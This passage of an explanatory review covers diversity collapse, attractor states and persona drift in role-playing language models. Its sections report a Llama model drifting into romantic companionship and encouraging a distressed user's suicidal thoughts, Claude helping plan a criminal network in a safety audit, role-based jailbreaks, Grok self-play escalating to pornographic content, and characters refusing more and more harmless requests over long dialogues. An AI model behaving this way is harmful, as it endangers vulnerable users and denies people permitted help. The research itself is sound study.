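Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability towards the replies the reference model already produced most often. Suppose Penrice could accept the soup in three equally good ways, which the reference model produces 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 5, and the shares become about 92, 7 and 1 per cent. The first reply gains share only because it was the most familiar.

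To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. People still rated the more predictable response as more helpful, and the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that the bias exists, though correctness ratings leave out other things that make a response helpful, such as clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. These values of $\alpha$ also can't be used directly to calculate $\gamma$, because the fit used log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a hundred-token reply, that is a hundred times larger, so the corresponding $\alpha$ would be far smaller than 0.57.

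The effect of typicality bias on a character is less clear. The formula uses the probability of a reply given the prompt, and the prompt includes the card. A curt "Leave it on the side" is typical of a reserved country doctor, so the bias could make Penrice more in character. If raters instead find ordinary helpful prose familiar, the bias would make him sound more like the assistant. The HelpSteer test can't distinguish these cases because it didn't vary a character.

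In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may lose variety because its training succeeded. The objective defines a target distribution, the $\pi^*$ above, and training moves the model towards it. If the target is narrow, better training produces a narrower model. They give two reasons why the target is usually narrow. First, differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a low $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the best-scoring reply. Second, when two replies score equally, tuning doesn't change their relative probabilities, so a good reply that was rare in the reference model stays rare, however low $\beta$ is.

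Their analysis also challenges a popular remedy. The penalty in the objective is the "reverse" KL divergence, which has a reputation for concentrating on one peak of a distribution, while "forward" KL has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty creates a different target, which can be just as narrow. What does work is changing the rewards. From the formula for $\pi^*$, two replies end up equally likely when

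$$r(x,y_1)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)=r(x,y_2)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a good reply that is ten times rarer than another needs only about 0.23 more reward to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues added such bonuses for good but rare outputs, and the language models' outputs became more varied without losing quality.

Slocum and colleagues changed the penalty instead. The KL penalty both keeps the model close to the reference model and rewards variety. They weighted these two effects separately and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons with different weights for variety. With more weight on variety, the model again wrote about different doctors, such as Alanna and Emma Hughes, in mostly intact prose. Raising the sampling temperature of the ordinary DPO model to 1.4 also changed the names, but some stories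 broke down into fragments of computer code. The experiment is good evidence that the objective causes at least part of the collapse, since the model and the data stayed the same.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Preference tuning is only one stage of training, and the narrowing could happen at another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage responsible in Olmo 3, whose developers published intermediate versions. They compared 13 of these versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, contested questions and stories, and drew 16 outputs per prompt from each. They mainly measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of outputs for the same prompt. For models that write out their reasoning first, they measured only the final answer.

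The checkpoints belong to three training lines. Think learned to reason by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and imitated a broader set of answers, without the reasoning. Both lines continued with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. RL-Zero used reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without imitation or DPO.

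| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks. In Think, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the loss and DPO very little. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues think the difference lies mainly in the fine-tuning data. Training on data from two teachers with similar outputs leaves little variety for DPO to remove, while a broader mix leaves more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though, because Instruct began from a model whose variety had already collapsed, and it recovered part of that variety while training on the broader mix.

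RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's output less varied, but it doesn't test preference tuning. Its rewards came mostly from automatic checks, with no KL penalty and none of the usual comparisons between stories. It also kept its variety partly because it improved less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent on the first attempt, while Think solved 93 per cent.

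The creative-writing results are the closest to role-play. On prompts from a collection of amateur stories, the base model's 16 outputs contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, on a scale from 1 (all the same) to 16 (nothing in common). Think and Instruct both scored about 2.6, yet a judge model rated their stories above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half its comparisons. Someone reading a single story from each model would choose Think or Instruct, and might not notice how similar their stories are until they had read about ten.

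Think's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but were more similar to one another in meaning. If Penrice behaved like this, he could declare his love in a hundred different wordings, and a check for repeated sentences would miss the repetition.

Other studies differ on how much of the loss comes from each training stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, collected 1,389 very short stories from successive checkpoints of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how well an unrelated model could predict each next token. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9 per cent less surprising per token in OLMo-2 and 25 per cent less in Zephyr. DPO then slightly reversed this change. The drop came before any preference data was used, so typicality bias in that data can't explain it, and the fine-tuning examples probably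 matter more here.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a larger role for DPO. They asked models to choose at random between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and measured how much of the probability was misplaced. For OLMo-2, the average error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, so DPO added about as much error as supervised fine-tuning did. Mistral-7B, which its developer describes as fine-tuned without RLHF, also sampled less accurately than its base model, so preference tuning can worsen the problem but isn't necessary for it.

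Models also increasingly serve as judges in training, and if tuning made them prefer the predictable style they write in, their judgments would narrow the next model further. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each checkpoint choose between stories from the other model family and found that training barely changed the preference for predictable stories. The best estimates of the change were all below one percentage point, and even for the pairs that differed most, an increase above about 5 points is unlikely. For small models at least, typicality bias seems to come mainly from people.

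### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

In one case, researchers have traced a repeated pattern back to individual training documents. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models from different developers simple requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent, "keeper" in 48 per cent and the name Elias in 26 per cent. More than half of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

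Human fiction doesn't explain this, because Elias appears about 900 times more often in the generated stories than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno then searched the published training data of Olmo 3, one of their four models. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, only 3,053 (3.8 per cent) contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 per cent in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent in the preferred responses for DPO, and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning.

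The model probably learned the pattern from these documents, but there are too few of them to explain why it became so common. Elias makes up about 53 of every million words in the post-training stories and about 2,400 in the generated ones, or 46 times as many. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this. Another possibility is that raters mildly preferred quiet, wistful stories. By the formula for the optimum, a 60 per cent preference at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies odds by 58, which could be enough to turn a rare pattern into a common one. Nobody has shown that raters had such a preference.

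Banning a model's most common answer doesn't restore variety. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When they gave the models a list of forbidden names, other names became the most common, and many of these were not real names. Similarly, when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of cases, and when they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent. A card that forbids flirting might likewise move Penrice to the next most common kind of warmth, such as confessing that only the newcomer understands him, which would obey the rule but miss its purpose.

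### Narrowing that removes errors, and training that restores variety

Less variety is sometimes an improvement. If a base model gets a sum wrong in seven different ways and a tuned model always gets it right, the tuned model is less varied only because it has stopped making errors. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of variety was of this kind by measuring variety again among only the correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 per cent of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. Between 57 and 64 per cent remained in maths, and 83 per cent remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions.

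Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can divide their narrowing in this way. The 97 per cent win rate suggests that some of the lost variety was bad stories. In role-play, too, a base model playing Penrice might write as though he were unmarried or begin writing the newcomer's lines, and the writer of the card would be glad to lose those replies. Amplifying a majority preference can also remove noise. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If nearly everyone would choose the same reply on reflection, a model that always gives it reflects their considered view rather than suppressing a minority.

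A stronger objection is that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model at all. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to one question coincide, and divided the model's figure by the figure for people:

$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

where $q(a)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $a$ and $p(a)$ is the share of people who give it. A ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 too much. In the earlier example, where people split 60 to 40 and the tuned model 98 to 2, $R$ is about 1.9. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 at the start. After enough supervised fine-tuning on people's real answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems the models started on both sides,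 between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards the human level from both directions.

This refutes the idea that language models are bound to lose variety and fits the Olmo 3 results. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the variety of its examples, so answers from two teachers produce a narrow model and answers from thousands of people produce a broad one. More survey answers bring the model closer to the people who gave them. But Skobelev and colleagues did not study preference tuning, in which more data brings a model closer to $\pi^*$, where a 60 per cent preference still becomes 98 per cent of outputs. Fine-tuning on examples of reserved and varied dialogue could therefore restore some of Penrice's range, provided that later preference tuning doesn't remove it again.

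### One reply per prompt, different replies to different prompts

All these findings about variety concern repeated answers to the same prompt. A character card works by making one prompt different from another, and a model can lose all its variety without losing its ability to respond to the card. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the reply, the total variety of a model's replies across many prompts splits into two parts:

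$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid X)+I(X;Y)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how unpredictable the replies are. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the unpredictability that remains once you know the prompt, and diversity collapse is a fall in this quantity. $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the reply depends on the prompt, and therefore whether the card still matters.

A model might receive Penrice's card half the time and a flirtatious barman's card the other half. If it always answers "Will you stay for dinner?" with a curt refusal as Penrice and a wink as the barman, its answer to each prompt never varies, but it follows both cards perfectly. A model that ignored the cards and chose the refusal or the wink at random, with equal odds, would score well on a test of variety but be useless for role-play.

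Real models can behave like the first of these. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction affected its answers, even though it couldn't produce the requested mixture. When they instead asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it was almost exactly right.

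Zhang and colleagues used this dependence on the prompt to recover some of the lost variety. They asked for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely list of five contains different jokes. In creative writing, this request made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Much of that variety was therefore still available after training, given a different prompt.

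Tuning can also make a model's replies to different prompts more alike. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced variety both among summaries of different texts and among repeated summaries of the same text. The study found no meaningful change in variety for general instructions. A persona model that always gives one kind of reply might therefore be following its card closely or ignoring it. To find out which, one has to change the card, keep the conversation the same and see whether the replies change.

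## What would make a behaviour an attractor

Diversity collapse makes a model's replies to a single prompt more alike. It doesn't by itself explain why role-plays that begin with a sprained wrist, a bowl of soup or a quarrel over parking would all end with Dr Penrice in love. If they do, and something in the model leads them to that ending, the pattern is an attractor.

### Three tests for a conversation

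The term "attractor" comes from the study of dynamical systems, whose next state depends on their present one. Friction eventually brings a pendulum to rest hanging straight down, however you push it. That position is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it are its basin. More exactly, an attractor is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, that draws in all nearby states, and that contains no smaller set with both properties. Without the last condition, the set of all possible states would always count as an attractor.

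In a conversation, the state is the text the model reads. That text grows with every round, so a conversation never returns to exactly the same state. Researchers therefore reduce each reply to a few numbers, such as an embedding or a judge's score for warmth, and look for a region where those numbers settle. This gives three tests:

1. Conversations that start differently reach the same region.
2. Once there, they stay for longer than chance would keep them.
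3. If something pushes them out, they return.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why all three are needed. Suppose each of Penrice's replies is either reserved or romantic, and only the previous reply affects the next.

| Pattern | Chance of turning romantic | Chance of turning reserved again | Romantic 40 replies after a reserved one | Romantic 40 replies after a romantic one | Average romantic spell |
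|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 83% | 17% | 83% | 83% | 6 replies |
| Attractor | 5% | 1% | 76% | 85% | 100 replies |
| Copying | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 96% | 1,000 replies |

The habit is a frequent response that doesn't depend on the previous reply. It therefore passes the first and third tests trivially, but it fails the second because its romantic spells last only as long as chance would make them. Copying passes only the second test, because the conversation continues with whatever it was already doing. Only the attractor both keeps a conversation in the behaviour and draws in conversations that began elsewhere. The attractor also differs from diversity collapse, because a model could word its declaration of love in a hundred ways and still make one every evening.

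The third test is the hardest to run. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tried it on GPT-4o-mini, which repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted passages written to look like natural continuations and grouped the endings by similarity. With 400 inserted tokens, 67 per cent of runs ended in a different group from their matching undisturbed runs. But two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different groups about 35 per cent of the time, so roughly half of the 67 per cent was due to chance.

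Whether the runs returned to their original group depended on how much text the software kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting a 400-token passage permanently moved about 36 per cent of runs out of that group. When it kept all the text, the same length of passage permanently moved about half, and a 1,500-token passage moved 75 to 80 per cent. Under the 12,000-character limit, the inserted passage had usually been dropped before the run ended, so some apparent returns may have happened only because the passage was no longer in the model's context.

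Earlier replies can cause a similar confusion. If a user changes the subject after twenty romantic replies, Penrice may go back to romance by copying those replies, which are still in the history. A good test would replace them with reserved ones and see whether he still returns to romance.

### Debates between copies of one model

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates on 20 controversial topics. Each debate opened with a neutral statement, and two models then argued for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. The debaters were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that replies wouldn't group together just because they shared a topic. Self-play debates began in a shared region of the embedding space, and over the turns each model's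 debates moved to a region of their own.

To measure how distinct those regions were, they compared the spread of a model's final replies with their distance from the nearest other model's. If $s_{A,i}$ is model $A$'s final reply in debate $i$, $\mu_A$ the average of those replies and $n_A$ their number, then

$$W(A)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i\|s_{A,i}-\mu_A\|^2,\qquad S(A)=\min_{B\neq A}\frac{\frac{1}{n_An_B}\sum_{i,j}\|s_{A,i}-s_{B,j}\|^2}{W(A)}$$

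The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so

$$S(A)=1+\min_{B\neq A}\frac{W(B)+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W(A)}$$

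Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. For Nemotron, the squared distance to the nearest model's centre is at most half its own spread. The plots of final replies do show models in separate, broad regions, so the basic finding may well be right, but these scores support it much less than they appear to.

As a control, Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant" instead of opposing sides. The models still ended in separate regions, so the debate format didn't create the pattern. When the researchers repeated some of the debates three times, the repeats ended in similar places.

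The models in mixed pairs moved towards each other, but unequally. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along a line from where it ended in self-play to where its partner did. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 per cent of the way on average and Claude Haiku only 27 per cent. Haiku also remarked on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners began to do the same. A pair's final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than the two models' final replies in self-play, although the gap grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

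This is partial evidence for the first test. Each model's debates ended alike even though the topics, roles and random seeds varied, but they all opened similarly, so it is unclear whether a debate that began as a love letter would end in the same place. Comparing final replies at turn 20 isn't enough for the second test, because a conversation might only be passing through that state. The third test remains open. A different partner is a constant disturbance, and the experiment didn't remove the partner to see whether the model went back.

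### The "spiritual bliss" endpoint

The best-known candidate for an attractor comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report that Anthropic published with the model in 2025. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other in 200 conversations of 30 turns each, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

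Conversations with much more varied starts sometimes reached the same state. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, including some harmful tasks, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network for the tester and ended with lines in the style of Zen verse. This is better evidence for the first test than a change of debate topic, although most of these conversations didn't reach the state. When the copies could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any bliss appeared.

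Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, partly replicated the result and found the same state in models from three other developers. They ran five self-play dialogues of 60 messages with each of seven models, and a judge model assigned each stretch of dialogue to one of six phases. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual phases within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them. The endpoint therefore passes the second test for four models, for the length of a dialogue. The first test is harder to judge from these runs because every dialogue opened with "Hello!" and the same open-ended prompt.

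The endpoint also changes between versions of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an independent summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (in about 72 per cent of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview. A companion page, *Section 7*, adds that 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself, without bliss or floods of emoji. Since the set-up was the same, training probably determines much of where a model ends up.

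*Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, comes closest to testing an attractor against explicit prohibitions. Two copies of GPT-5.2, left to talk freely, tended to design frameworks and procedures. In a further test, the system prompt forbade frameworks, decision trees, versioned drafts and similar habits, and asked for natural conversation. The copies began by discussing why busy days feel alike, but by turn 22 one of them was offering a branching menu of options, and the conversation ended with a set of rules for writing a paragraph. This looks like a drift back to the model's usual endpoint, though it is a single example. When the models were under the same prohibitions but also had climbing as a subject, three runs stayed on climbing, though they became very technical. Having a definite subject seems to have weakened the tendency to drift.

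The same post tested versions of Olmo from different stages of training, with five runs each. One version from supervised fine-tuning repeated itself word for word in every run. The version after DPO wrote varied material, including a fantasy story and programming tutorials. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five runs ended in meditative fragments such as "Just being. Together." Five runs are too few to attribute this ending to a training stage, and the post reports no single endpoint typical of the finished model. Still, these runs give no sign that preference tuning by itself creates an attractor.

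### What changes when one speaker is a person

The models in these conversations talked to copies of themselves, to other models or, in the safety tests, to an automated auditor, never to a person. Two copies of a model have the same leanings, so each can reply with a slightly stronger version of what the other just wrote. A person may interrupt this escalation by losing interest, disagreeing or leaving.

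A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of Penrice's messages is 0.9 times as warm as the message it answers, plus 0.5 for the model's own leaning:

$$w_{\text{reply}}=0.9\,w_{\text{message}}+0.5$$

With invented numbers, if Penrice talks to a copy of himself, his warmth settles at 5, where $0.9\times5+0.5=5$. If he talks to a newcomer whose messages are only 0.3 times as warm as his, the warmth of each reply is $0.27$ times that of his previous reply, plus $0.5$, and it settles below 0.7. With a newcomer who returns all his warmth, it reaches 5 again. The model is the same in all three cases, so an endpoint found in self-play may never appear with a reserved user and may appear quickly with an affectionate one.

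### The Assistant Axis: another attractor or a weak hold?

Researchers can also look inside a model as it moves away from its usual character. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a trait. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies. A judge model removed replies that didn't take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model without a role and computed

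$$v=\bar a_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\rho\in R}\bar a_{\rho}$$

where $\bar a$ is an average activation vector and $R$ the set of roles. The direction $v$ is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character. When the researchers pushed activations towards the assistant end, the models became harder to draw into harmful roles, so the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it.

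Emotional troubles, questions about the nature of AI, and requests for writing in a particular voice all moved the models away from the assistant end. Penrice's card asks for such a voice from the start, so a model playing him is probably some way from the assistant end before the newcomer says anything.

In one case that resembles a companion app, a simulated user in distress told Llama 3.3 70B that they were growing attached to it. Llama first replied that its purpose was to help, but later said it had never interacted with anyone like this user. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a shorter account of the research, reports that Llama gradually presented itself as the user's romantic companion. Its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Llama had no character card and the user raised the subject of attachment, so in this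 case the model followed the user's lead into romance.

Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activations could move. With $v$ scaled to length 1, activation capping replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position along the axis and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed. If $h$ is above $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back to $\tau$. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get round a model's safeguards) by nearly 60 per cent. Performance on four benchmarks, covering instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, didn't fall overall.

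When they replayed the distressed user's messages with capping on, Llama's replies remained supportive, suggested contact with other people and acknowledged the danger. But capping is designed to keep a model close to its assistant persona, and none of the four benchmarks measured role-play. Capping could stop Penrice from declaring his love but also make him sound less in character.

A model may leave the assistant region because another attractor pulls it in, or only because training holds it loosely in its default character. If there is a second attractor, the model's position should depend on where it already was, and an ordinary question shouldn't easily bring it back. If the model is only loosely held, its position should depend mostly on what the user says.

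The evidence suggests that the model's previous position has only a weak effect on its next reply. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where that reply fell on the axis, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the previous position. The result isn't decisive, because successive messages in an emotional conversation resemble one another, so some of the effect attributed to the latest message could come from the conversation's history. In another example, a prompt had put Qwen in the role of a dealer in insider information, but requests for ordinary explanations brought it back to the assistant region, where it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues regard this as a sign that the assistant is an attractor, although in this case the change followed from the user's questions.

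When the researchers pushed activations very far from the assistant end of the axis, Llama and Gemma both began to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt. This hints at a common endpoint away from the assistant, but it is weak evidence of a link to the bliss endpoint, because the push was artificial and Qwen often invented a human life story instead. The axis measures distance from the assistant, so a romantic doctor and a mystical oracle could be equally far away.

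### Drift that levels off

If the hold is weak, a character might be expected to drift further with every round. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off instead. At each turn they measured $D_t$, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a test model and those of GPT-4.1, given the same history. In one task, a user spent eight turns pressing the model to abandon rules about format and tone. In another, models played customers with a set profile and goal in a shop or at an airline, which is a simple form of role-play. They describe the drift as

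$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the level at which drift stops, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\eta_t,\qquad \hat D^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means high divergence tends to fall. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the software restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

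The evidence for levelling off is more convincing than the evidence for a restoring force. If divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with each value independent of the last, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about $-1$. So a negative slope doesn't show that anything pulls the model back. Similarly, a habit in the earlier table "returns" without any attractor. Eight turns are also too few to rule out slower drift over an evening of conversation.

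If the equation is roughly right, then with $b=-0.2$ a reminder that lowers divergence by 5 still lowers it by about 2.6 three turns later, but by only 0.5 after ten. Because the effect fades, only regular reminders would keep divergence lower. Repeating the reminder every five turns would keep the average about 5 lower. In some of the runs, drift did resume after a reminder. The equation also fits the finding of Leins and colleagues that repeating the character description reduced drift without ending it.

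Bounded drift is compatible with attractors, since a stable level of divergence is an attractor for that one measure. The result counts against the idea that characters must get steadily worse. It doesn't identify the behaviour they settle into, because Penrice in love and Penrice listing wrist exercises could have the same divergence. A stable level can still be unacceptable, as when a doctor flirts in every third reply for the rest of the conversation.

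### What is missing for romance

Two informal experiments found sexual or romantic content among the states that conversations settle into. For *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), Bricknell gave DeepSeek V3 a thousand long conversations, followed by a question about which part of it felt most alive. The answers formed five clusters, one of which was "sensual / embodied". But about 20 per cent of the input conversations were close to pornographic, and Bricknell attributes the cluster to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such cluster. DeepSeek V3 was following its input, so the result fails the first test. A reader of the post also pointed out that the question may have produced the clusters.

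The other case is Grok 4.1 Fast talking to itself. In the comments on *Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader noticed that the analysis of Grok's five conversations reported escalating pornographic content, mainly in two of them. The post's author thought this was mostly specific to Grok but hadn't looked for it systematically in other models. These conversations are the most direct sign that a model can end up at sexual content without a user introducing it, but there are only a few of them, and they involved no user and no character.

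Larger studies of companionship often can't show whether a behaviour is an attractor because of how they simulate users. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage one-sided emotional attachment, the simulated users outside the control group must keep escalating even when the chatbot tries to redirect them. This is a sensible way to test resistance, but a chatbot that gives in does so under pressure from the user.

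A test of Penrice would need users who are friendly but never ask for romance, and stories that begin in clearly different ways. Researchers could identify his declarations of love using the definition in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which covers messages in which a chatbot explicitly expresses attraction or a desire for romance towards the user. It excludes general kindness, so Penrice's stiff thanks for the soup would not count. Researchers would continue the conversations well past the first declaration, then rewrite his recent replies as reserved ones and see whether he declares his love again. They would also need undisturbed runs for comparison. They would need to repeat the test on the model before preference tuning, because romance is common in fiction and an attractor could come from pretraining.

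Existing work shows that some models reach recognisable endpoints when talking to themselves, and that a model can go along with a distressed user who turns the conversation romantic. No study appears to have shown that a model playing a reserved character reaches romance from varied starting points with a user who doesn't seek it, stays there, and returns after an interruption. Nor does any study appear to have shown that fine-tuning causes this.

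## What the character changes and what the model's default keeps

When Dr Penrice straps a sprained wrist and sends the patient home, he behaves as his card describes. A model without the card would probably also give brief, sensible advice about a wrist, so the scene is poor evidence that the card changed the model's behaviour. To measure the card's effect, researchers have to compare the character with the model's default in the same situation. Two large studies made this comparison, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether a character fades.

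### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. Over 102 rounds, the ratings for knowledge, style and in-character consistency all fell. When the user asked for things like recipes and travel plans, the ratings were significantly below where they started by round 7 and never recovered. When the user interviewed the character, the ratings were significantly lower only in the last rounds. The gap between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens.

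Part of that gap may come from the choice of messages. At least four of the 102 ordinary requests are about the chatbot itself, such as who made it and what data it can access, which prompts the model to answer as an assistant. Four messages are too few to explain the whole decline, but each answer stays in the conversation history, where it can affect later replies.

The characters became more like the model's default rather than simply becoming erratic. The researchers used a program to find words that distinguished a character's replies from those of the same model without a card. For Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, one such word was "Magnificent", while replies without a card more often contained "As an AI". As the dialogues went on, the characters used their typical words less often and the default's more often. After the full dialogue, the program found 41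 per cent fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start.

By the end, the characters also refused harmful requests about as often as the default, or more often, which fits the same pattern. But they refused more and more harmless requests during the interviews too, even though they had started above the default's rate. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first explained how to stage a massacre for a television show but refused after 102 rounds. Some refusals were in character, as when the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff declined to look up Minnie Mouse's address. Still, long interviews seem to have made the characters more restrictive than the default, which a simple return to the default wouldn't predict.

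Models playing characters followed general instructions less well than the default model did, but the difference shrank as they lost the character. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), adding a persona also lowered strict instruction following in all eight models tested, although the depth of expert content generally rose. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

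### Removing the card at a single decision

A rating for a whole reply can't show whether the card changed a particular choice. To measure that, *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had language models continue them. Half were English short stories from magazines published in 2026, and half were unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. The researchers checked that none of the tested models knew the texts.

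The researchers stopped each of 40 stories 50 to 70 per cent of the way through. A model used the text before that point to write a card for each main character, covering traits, speech, relationships, private knowledge and the limits of the character's abilities. Six models then each replayed every story from that point, making 240 replays. In each replay, one model played all the main characters, while a separate model decided who acted next and what followed from each action. Nobody directed the plot. The characters had no access to the human author's ending, which the researchers used for comparison.

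A judge model went through the replays and listed 3,846 consequential choices. At each one, the researchers replaced the card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the model choose again. The character kept its name, its location, its memories of events and the replay's history so far. The new choice shows what a finished chatbot does by default, which may differ from what a base model would write.

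The judge sorted every action by how hard the character pushed:

- **Yield:** give way or drop a claim.
- **Hold:** wait, watch or avoid acting.
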